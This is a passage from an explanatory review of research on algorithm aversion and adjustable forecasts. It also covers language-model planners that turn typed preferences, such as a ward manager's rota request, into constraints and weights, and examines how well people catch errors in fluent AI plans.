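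People were about as likely to choose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10, although its typical error was far larger than either limit. On average, they moved forecasts by 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10, 2.6 when it was 5, and 1.3 when it was 2. They seem to have taken the limit as a hint about how large a correction should be. Designers should therefore expect the ends of a slider to influence operators, even if those limits are arbitrary.

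People are also more willing to use another person's forecasts when they can adjust them. In a further study of about 2,000 people, permission to adjust forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 46% to 69% and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

### Why a slightly worse forecast can still pay

In the third study, 818 people made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, learned how they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. The table gives the average error in the second round for each method.

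| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model's forecast, changed by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model's forecast, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model's forecast, changed by any amount | 20.3 |
| Own forecast | 24.5 |

People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or unlimited changes, and that comparison also favoured limited changes.

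Small changes barely altered the accuracy of the model's forecasts, but allowing them helped because many people would otherwise have ignored the model. Combining the errors in this table with the shares from the second study gives a rough estimate of the gain. If 47% of people use the unchanged model and the rest forecast for themselves, the average error is 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5, or about 21.5. If 70% use a model they can adjust, it is 0.70 × 17.9 + 0.30 × 24.5, or about 19.9. The gain would disappear if the average error of the adjusted forecasts rose to about 20.3, two percentiles worse than the model's own.

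Being allowed to adjust the model's forecasts also affected what people thought of it. Those who could adjust them in the first round were more satisfied, and people with a limit of 10 were as satisfied as people with no limit. Those who could make adjustments also rated the model higher relative to themselves, and in the second round 30% of them chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it. Part of that difference may be because the people who could not adjust anything made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not yet found out how hard the task was.

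### When the change does harm

The gain from letting people change the forecasts disappears if they would use the model anyway. In the first round of the third study, everyone had to use the model in some way. People who could not change its forecasts did about as well as those who could change them by up to 10 (p = 0.53) and better than those who could change them without limit (p = 0.02).

Letting people adjust a model can also lead them to use one they would have been right to avoid. Suppose the model's average error were 30 percentiles, worse than the 24.5 of unaided forecasters. Raising its use from 47% to 70% would then add about 1.3 percentiles to the average error, unless people's corrections made up for it. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people may be unwilling to use a much worse model even if they can adjust it, but they didn't test this.

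A tight limit on adjustments does the most damage when the operator knows something decisive. Psychologists call this the broken leg problem. In the anecdote, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues retell, a model predicts very well whether people will go to the cinema in a given week, but anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person. If the model gives a 90% chance and the user may change it by only ten percentage points, the forecast for someone with a broken leg is still at least 80%.

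Limiting the number of changes instead of their size would avoid this. In the first study, people who could overrule half of the forecasts by any amount chose the model almost as often as those limited to changes of up to 10 percentiles, and they were more accurate than people who could not change any forecasts. This kind of limit suits an operator who occasionally has information the model lacks, provided the operator still has changes left when that information arrives.

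Participants in these experiments who declined the model never saw its forecasts, whereas a dispatcher or allocator normally sees every recommendation and can override any of them. Because these operators can already change recommendations as much as they like, the finding about limits on changes is more useful to them. A retailer that capped its allocators' changes at, say, 10% might improve its results without annoying them. An airline could not cap a captain's changes this way, because the captain has the final say over where to land.

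### Seeing the model or controlling it

Participants in the 2016 studies did not see how the model worked, so those studies could not show whether an explanation would have had the same effect as being allowed to adjust the forecasts. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, varied both. They asked 280 people recruited online to predict how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. The model added up the separate effects of six factors, such as temperature and time of day. Some participants saw a curve for each factor showing how the forecast changed with it.

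Seventy-four percent of the people who could adjust the model by up to 50 bikes chose to use it, compared with 51% of those who could not adjust it (p = 0.003). Seeing the curves made little difference, as 64% of those who saw them chose the model, compared with 60% of those who did not (p = 0.72). The errors followed a similar pattern.

| Average error, in bikes | Saw the curves | Did not see them |
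|---|---|---|
| Could not change the model's forecasts | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Could change them by up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Could change them by any amount | 96.6 | 102.7 |

Adjustment had a statistically significant effect on accuracy (p < 0.001), but the curves did not (p = 0.09). Errors were still lower with the curves in all three rows, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect that small reliably. The curves had a much smaller effect than adjustment in this study, and it remains unclear whether they had any effect.

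People may have learned from the curves even when they declined to use the model and never saw its forecasts. For instance, the curves showed how demand varied through the day. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed the same kind of learning in a pilot test, where people who had seen the two-factor weights began to give prices close to the model's before seeing its forecast. Users can thus learn from a simple visible model, but they will also learn its questionable values, such as $350,000 for a third bathroom.

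In the bike experiment, everyone with free use saw the model's forecasts, and this group made the smallest errors, though not significantly smaller than the group with a limit of 50. The model missed by about 80 bikes on average. Only 68 of the 280 people beat it, and all but one of them had access to its forecasts.

Operators can control the result by adjusting a forecast, or control the process by influencing how the model arrives at it. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, which has the same main title as the 2016 paper, compared the two kinds of control with online participants. Choosing which algorithm to train made people less averse to the model, but choosing its input factors did not. Controlling both the process and the result was no better than controlling either alone. The researchers only partly replicated the earlier finding on adjustable forecasts.

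Adjustable weights are closer to control over the process. Setting a factor's weight to zero is the same as removing an input, and that kind of control did not help in Cheng and Chouldechova's study. This may be one reason that pilots with NASA's sliders often rejected the recommended airport without adjusting the weights. The comparison is loose, since a slider reorders a list within seconds, while the study's participants made their choices before the model existed.

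*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites studies of business forecasting in which letting people choose the model raised satisfaction and reduced later changes to the forecasts. People did not always pick the best model, but they were good at avoiding the worst. That skill may be enough if a planning aid offers a few sensible presets.

Kilburn and Jackson (2025) report in a conference poster, *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, that letting people customise a decision aid had no significant effect on their trust, while prior experience lowered it. This does not contradict the other results, which mostly concern whether people choose to use an aid, but it is evidence against the idea that control makes people think better of any aid.

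### A running total instead of an explanation

Kilburn and Jackson suggest trying transparency and feedback instead. *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) compared several explanations with feedback on how well the advice had performed.

In one study, 609 online participants ran an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order before they knew the demand. On 30 of the days, most of them entered an order, saw an AI's recommendation, and chose between the two. Some also saw the AI's cumulative profit beside their own. Only 52 participants earned more than the AI.

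| What people saw besides the recommended order | Days on which they followed it | Trust afterwards, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| General information only | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why the AI orders as it does | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates the order, step by step | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both explanations | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Running profit of the AI and the user | 48.2% | 4.84 |

Trust was highest among people who saw the running profits, whether demand was steady or erratic, but they did not follow the advice significantly more often than people who had only general information (p = 0.44). People with both explanations followed it less (p = 0.015). Altintas and colleagues think seeing the calculation persuaded participants that they could work out a better order themselves.

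The running profits may have helped because one day's result is weak evidence of whether an order was wise. In an invented example, the AI earns $10 a day more than the user on average, but the daily difference has a standard deviation of $50. The AI would then earn more than the user on only 58% of days. After 30 days, its average lead would be $300 with a standard deviation of 50 × √30, or $274, so it would have about an 86% chance of being ahead overall. Running profits would therefore usually show the AI's advantage, even though a user judging it day by day would often see it do worse.

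Altintas and colleagues believe that participants judged the AI by how close it came to each day's demand, although it was designed for long-run profit. When demand was erratic, participants' use of the advice started high and fell by about one percentage point a day. Following every recommendation in that condition would have raised their profits by 27%, compared with 3% when demand was steady.

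The feedback group joined in September 2022, four months after the others, so the comparison was not fully randomised. The higher trust remained after the researchers adjusted for people's initial trust in AI, which makes an existing difference between the groups a less likely explanation.

The result seems to conflict with the 2015 finding that watching an algorithm perform puts people off using it, but the two studies measured different things. The earlier participants had to commit to one source of forecasts. The bread sellers could choose again each day and reported their trust at the end, and although their trust rose, their behaviour hardly changed.

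This kind of feedback requires many similar decisions whose results arrive quickly and can be added up. Stock planners make such decisions. A pilot may divert a few times in a career and never learns how the other airport would have turned out, so a tool can't calculate a total to show them.

### From volunteers to operators

Experience may make people more reluctant to take advice from software. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people often followed advice more when it came from an algorithm than from a person, although this preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. In the summary that Collins quotes in *Algorithm aversion*, professionals who forecast regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

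Military training made no such difference in an experiment on identifying aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with a sample from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The public rejected correct advice 45.1% of the time and the West Point group 44.4%. Both groups did this more often than they accepted wrong advice. The two results can both be right, because people at an academy have had military training but not years of experience on the job.

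The studies of adjustable forecasts apply best to the decision to use an aid at all, because that is roughly what participants decided before their 20 forecasts. A dispatcher makes a similar choice when deciding whether to open the planner in an emergency. The studies provide less evidence on whether that dispatcher would spot a particular bad recommendation. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that professional forecasters would be an especially informative group to test next, since they may have information the model lacks and so make better large adjustments than students did.

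Small corrections are also harder to define when the advice is a choice instead of a number. An allocator can send 17 bags instead of 16, but a pilot advised to divert to Hanover cannot adjust that choice slightly. Radiotherapy sliders allow something close to a small correction, because a physician can shift the dose gradually within limits that no plan may break. For a ranked list, an aid could let operators pick any option that scores within a small margin of the best and ask for a reason only when they choose a lower-scoring one. That would preserve some control with little loss in decision quality, as long as the scores are roughly right. At Hamburg they were not, because the ranking left out traffic, and a pilot would have had to give a reason for choosing Berlin even though it was the better option.

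## Telling a planner what matters in plain language

Operators with sliders or on/off goals can change only the factors that the designers built in. A pilot who heard that Hanover was filling up had nowhere to enter that fact. A planning aid built on a language model, the technology behind chatbots, accepts typed sentences, so the pilot could write "Hanover is nearly full". The planner still calculates with numbers and rules, so a language model has to translate the sentence into one of those forms. The operator usually sees the sentence and the finished plan, but not the translation.

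### One sentence, three rotas

In an invented case, a ward manager is planning next week's shifts. Ana, one of the nurses, has just returned from sick leave, so the manager types "avoid night shifts for Ana if you can". On two of the nights, only Ana or an agency nurse can cover the shift. The agency charges £300 for one night and £800 for both.

| | Ana's night shifts | Agency bill |
|---|---|---|
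| Rota A | 0 | £800 |
| Rota B | 1 | £300 |
| Rota C | 2 | £0 |

The manager's meaning can shift at each of four steps.

1. **Sentence to rule.** The language model may turn "if you can" into a hard constraint, meaning a rule that no plan may break, because agency cover makes it possible to spare Ana entirely. Or it may create a soft constraint, a preference that the planner can trade against cost. It also has to settle whether a late shift that ends at 2 a.m. is a night shift.
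2. **Rule to weight.** A soft constraint needs a weight. If each of Ana's nights counts as a cost of w pounds, the totals are 800 for A, 300 + w for B and 2w for C. The lowest total belongs to C when w is under 300, to B when it is between 300 and 500, and to A above that. The manager never mentioned a figure.
3. **Weight to plan.** A solver, which is a program that searches for the plan with the best total, follows the formula exactly even if the formula is wrong. A language model that writes the rota itself may break the rules.
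4. **Plan to explanation.** The language model describes the result: "This rota limits Ana's nights while controlling agency costs." A manager could read that sentence above any of the three rotas and find nothing wrong with it.

If the language model sets w at 200, Ana gets both nights, and the manager may conclude from the explanation that nobody else was available. If the manager replies that Ana really shouldn't work nights, the model might raise w to 280, which changes nothing, or to 600, which adds £800 to the bill. Neither value produces rota B, the right choice for a manager who would pay up to £400 to spare Ana a night.

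A better explanation would give the cost of each change: "Ana has two nights. Sparing her one would cost £300, and sparing her both would cost £800." The manager could then choose without knowing that a weight existed, much as physicians could see what they gave up by moving each radiotherapy slider.

### Meaning lost in translation

*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users write rules in their own words and mark each as hard or soft. The group's previous system had a slider for how strictly the software enforced each rule, but users struggled to choose a value or tell what effect it had.

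A language model translates the hard rules into temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "this must happen before that". It then translates the result back into words, and the user approves or deletes it. A program called a model checker tests each plan against the approved rules. For the soft rules, a second language model rates the plan from one to five stars and gives a reason.

Lee and colleagues checked 36 translations of rules that participants had written and found that four had lost a logical connection. For example, one rule required that the cook get at least one snack during the cooking, but its translation only required a snack at some point, so a plan that served it after dinner would pass.

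The translations were 83% similar to versions that the researchers wrote by hand, measured by how many characters someone would have to edit to make them match. A translation that drops a vital condition can score higher than one that makes a harmless change of name, so the figure doesn't show how many rules would have worked. The translator was a small model, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes.

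Translating the rule back into words gives the user a chance to catch the error. But the user has just written the rule and knows what it means, so they may not notice that "the cook must get a snack" leaves out a condition. In studies with general users and domain experts, people found the system more useful and satisfying when they could set both kinds of rule. These judgements may not reflect such errors, because a user who never noticed the missing condition would have no reason to rate the system lower.

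A language model can also translate a person's words faithfully when those words don't match what the person would do. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) used 1,053 written strategies for Risk, a board game in which players place troops on a map and try to conquer it. Each strategy was paired with a record of where the troops should go. One player wrote, "I think Red would be the place to go". The language model turned this into rules that put all 14 troops on the red continent, but the recorded placement had two on red and nine on blue.

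Alrashedy and colleagues inspected 100 examples and traced most errors to ambiguous descriptions or unstated goals, which could easily have misled a human assistant too. Overall, about 82% of the territories in the extracted rules were correct, and the rules included 81% of the territories they should have.

For comparison, they also built a planner that closely follows the ward manager's chain. A language model read the strategy, chose which of nine constraints applied and set weights for six goals, and a solver then produced the plan. Its accuracy was 63%. When the chosen constraints could not all hold at once, the planner kept the largest set that could and dropped the others. On a ward, a dropped rule could be the one about Ana, so the manager would need to be told which rules were dropped.

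### What the Risk players noticed

Alrashedy and colleagues then had 18 people, with an average age of about 22, describe strategies to three versions of their planner. One followed the player's strategy, one played only to win, and one deliberately worked against the strategy. Players rated the first version significantly higher than the other two on alignment with their intentions, transparency, usability and trust.

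Their ratings did not reliably distinguish the planner that ignored them from the one that opposed them. An operator may therefore sense that a plan is off without knowing whether the software has a different goal or has misread the request.

Alrashedy and colleagues credit the higher ratings to their method, which pairs each intention with an explicit rule. But the three versions differed in whether the planner followed the player's intentions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of showing the rules. Testing that would require two planners that follow the player's intentions equally well, only one of which displays its rules. The transparency ratings may partly reflect how much people liked the plan.

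### Broken rules and wrong weights

Some systems skip the solver and have the language model write the schedule directly. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) gave 13 language models scheduling problems, including nurse rotas, and reworded them without changing their meaning. The models did not perform reliably across the different wordings. Two managers with the same wishes for the same ward could therefore get a valid rota and an invalid one because they phrased the request differently.

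*Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) tested 13 models on 300 scheduling problems. The best, GPT-5.5, produced valid schedules for 57% of them when it worked directly from the text. Adding a solver helped ten of the models, by as much as 52 percentage points, and hurt the other three. A solver works only on the problem the model gives it, so it doesn't help a model that sets the problem up badly.

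Newer models may do better, and ordinary software can catch many of the remaining failures. For example, it takes only simple arithmetic to check that every nurse has 11 hours between shifts. A wrong weight is harder to catch. Rota C breaks no rule, so it would pass every automatic check, even though it gives Ana two nights that the manager would have paid to avoid.

In long conversations, a user's preferences may also lose influence as planning unfolds. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) lists this as one reason for language models' limited performance as planners. The manager's sentence about Ana might shape the first draft but have little effect on the fifth.

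### How people do the same translation

Specialists who build optimisation models have long turned other people's wishes into formulas. For *It Was a Magical Box*, Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 of these specialists, from fields such as logistics, healthcare and defence, for an average of 44 minutes each.

Clients' first descriptions of their problems were usually vague and sometimes contradictory, and the specialists clarified them through meetings, emails and site visits. Specific questions worked better than open ones. One specialist said that when customers looked at the model, they nearly always pointed out a restriction that nobody had mentioned.

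Showing people a draft solution was one of the best ways to discover such gaps. One education specialist showed administrators sample course schedules, and others used maps or drawings. Specialists preferred small examples because people could not follow a large solution well enough to criticise it. The ward manager might struggle to say what a night of Ana's time is worth, but would object at once to a rota that gave her two nights.

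The same conversations helped win acceptance. One specialist said of clients that "if you leave them behind, they have zero trust in the model". At Tapestry, the fashion company, allocators also seemed reassured that colleagues had helped develop the model. But the interviews cover only the specialists' side, and six of the 15 specialists were doctoral students. The people who had to use the schedules might have given other reasons for accepting them.

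Lawless and colleagues think language models could shorten this process by offering clients several concrete versions of a vague goal to choose from, as the table of three rotas does. They also warn that people without training often can't check what a language model produces. One consultant feared that someone could get a wrong answer from such a tool "and not know it". A specialist who misunderstands a client will probably find out at the next meeting, but a manager who gets a rota in ten seconds may post it without noticing a mistake.

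### Less effort, less control

Niwa, Koyama and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, compared typed requests with explicit limits. Twelve people with experience in interface design or software adjusted the look of web applications. Each application had five settings, such as icon size, and two conflicting goals, such as speed and accuracy. An optimisation program suggested which settings to test next.

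With the explicit version, people marked ranges of settings for the program to avoid. With the language version, they typed a request. A language model then chose the best match from eight candidates the program had generated and gave reasons for its choice.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Workload | Lower with typed requests (p = 0.034) |
| Sense of control | Higher with explicit limits (p = 0.032) |
| Trust | No reliable difference |
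| Quality of the designs | No reliable difference (p = 0.204) |
| Preference | 8 of 12 preferred typed requests |

Niwa and colleagues had expected the written reasons to raise trust, but some participants could not tell how far the program had followed their requests, and one estimated that it had done so about half the time. The method makes this likely, because if someone asked for a score of at least 80 and none of the eight candidates reached it, the language model still had to pick one and justify the choice.

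The explicit limits stayed on the screen, where people could check them and see how the search responded. The typed version kept a history of the exchange, including the reasons for each suggestion, but those reasons do not prove that the program followed the request. The ward manager's screen could show the typed request beside an editable rule reading "each of Ana's nights counts as £200". Niwa and colleagues did not test a combination like that.

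Across this experiment and an earlier one with 18 people, 170 of 187 typed requests asked for a result, such as better accuracy. Only 31 concerned a particular setting, and 26 of those also asked for a result. Typed requests seem to suit people who know what they want but not how to get it. Requests for a result also leave the most for the software to fill in.

The earlier experiment included a program that chose the settings without human input. People felt more in control when they could type requests, but their designs scored lower than the program's (p = 0.001). The scores came from formulas used in place of real users, so, as in the 2007 drone-planning experiment, people had little chance to show how much their input could help.

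### A chatbot and a dashboard

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries answered questions about a simulated factory. Each manager used either a dashboard of charts and filters or a chatbot built on the language model GPT-4o, and both tools used the same data. The first of three tasks was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the later ones required more figures and more comparisons.

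| | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, easy task | 93% | 86% |
| Accuracy, medium task | 87% | 83% |
| Accuracy, hard task | 47% | 50% |
| Time, easy task | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Time, medium task | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Time, hard task | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Over all three tasks, the chatbot and the dashboard did not differ reliably in accuracy (76% and 73%) or time. The chatbot was clearly faster on the easy task, and its accuracy advantage shrank significantly between the easy task and the hard one. Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard keeps many figures in view for comparison, while a chatbot gives answers one at a time and the user has to remember them.

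Managers rated their workload lower with the chatbot, although the gap was less than half as large on the hard task as on the easy one. Figliè and colleagues write that the advantage disappeared, but their own estimates still show a reliable one on the hard task. Managers were neither more accurate nor faster with the chatbot on that task, so finding the work easier is a poor sign that an answer is right.

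After each task, the managers rated how likely they would be to act on the information from the chatbot or dashboard alone. The two groups did not differ (p = 0.44), nor did they differ when the question added a colleague's second opinion. Managers were more willing to rely on the chatbot than on the dashboard if they could check the information with another tool (p = 0.009).

This measure, called intended reliance, records what people say they would do, and no manager had to accept or reject a recommendation. The questions were also new and untested, so Figliè and colleagues call the result exploratory.

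Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice may have affected the comparison between easy and hard ones. The harder tasks also had more than one defensible answer, and the scores reflect the researchers' scoring rules. The managers were asking about data rather than stating priorities for a plan, so the study is most relevant to the last step of the ward manager's chain, where the operator tries to understand a result through conversation.

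### Accepting a fluent plan that breaks a rule

An assistant can reduce misunderstandings by asking questions first, as the optimisation specialists did. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such questions affect people's checking of the assistant's answers. They gave 180 online participants everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each had three strict requirements, which stayed on the screen. Every participant saw one answer that met all three requirements and two that each broke one.

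Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the answer they received followed those preferences. For example, someone who wanted to fit a lock without help might get a suitable lock with a two-week delivery, although the requirements allowed only one week.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted an answer that broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |
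| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Treating these shares like the earlier reliance figures gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 without questions and 0.7 with them, while the bias moves from 0 to about −0.4. The questions made people more willing to accept any answer but hardly changed how well they told good answers from bad ones. The calculation is rough because some people may have rejected a correct answer as a matter of taste. This was more likely without questions, when the answer was based on a guess about their preferences.

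People accepted 60% of answers with an error on a subject they had been asked about, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere, and they were also less likely to identify the error. They were more satisfied with the assistant and felt better understood, but their general trust in it did not change. A ward manager who had just answered a question about Ana's hours might therefore check Ana's shifts less carefully than anyone else's.

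Fluent explanations don't always have this effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the reasoning test for admission to American law schools. With a language model's explanation, people agreed with 89% of its correct answers and recovered from 48% of its wrong ones, compared with 63% and 28% when they saw only the answer. The explanations improved both parts of appropriate reliance, but people still failed to recover from about half of the wrong answers.

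The difference may be that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument about it, whereas an explanation of a rota depends on weights and staffing data that the manager can't see. A fluent explanation therefore gives the manager little to test. Zheng and colleagues' participants did have the requirements in front of them, but they spent less time looking at them.

The kind of prompt also affects how often people miss errors in a plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts designed to make people think critically about AI-generated plans, some of which contained errors. People prompted about assumptions missed errors least often, and those given "what if" prompts missed them most often. This difference was statistically significant but modest, and no other pair of groups differed reliably. Perhaps "what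 if" prompts lead people to explore variations on a plan, while prompts about assumptions lead them to check what the plan depends on.

For the ward manager, a list of assumptions could read: "I treated 'if you can' as a preference worth £200 a night. I did not count shifts that end by 2 a.m. as nights." The manager could correct either line in a few seconds. The list would not include a condition that the language model had dropped without recording it, as it dropped the cooking from the rule about the snack. The manager has to count Ana's nights in the rota to catch such an omission.
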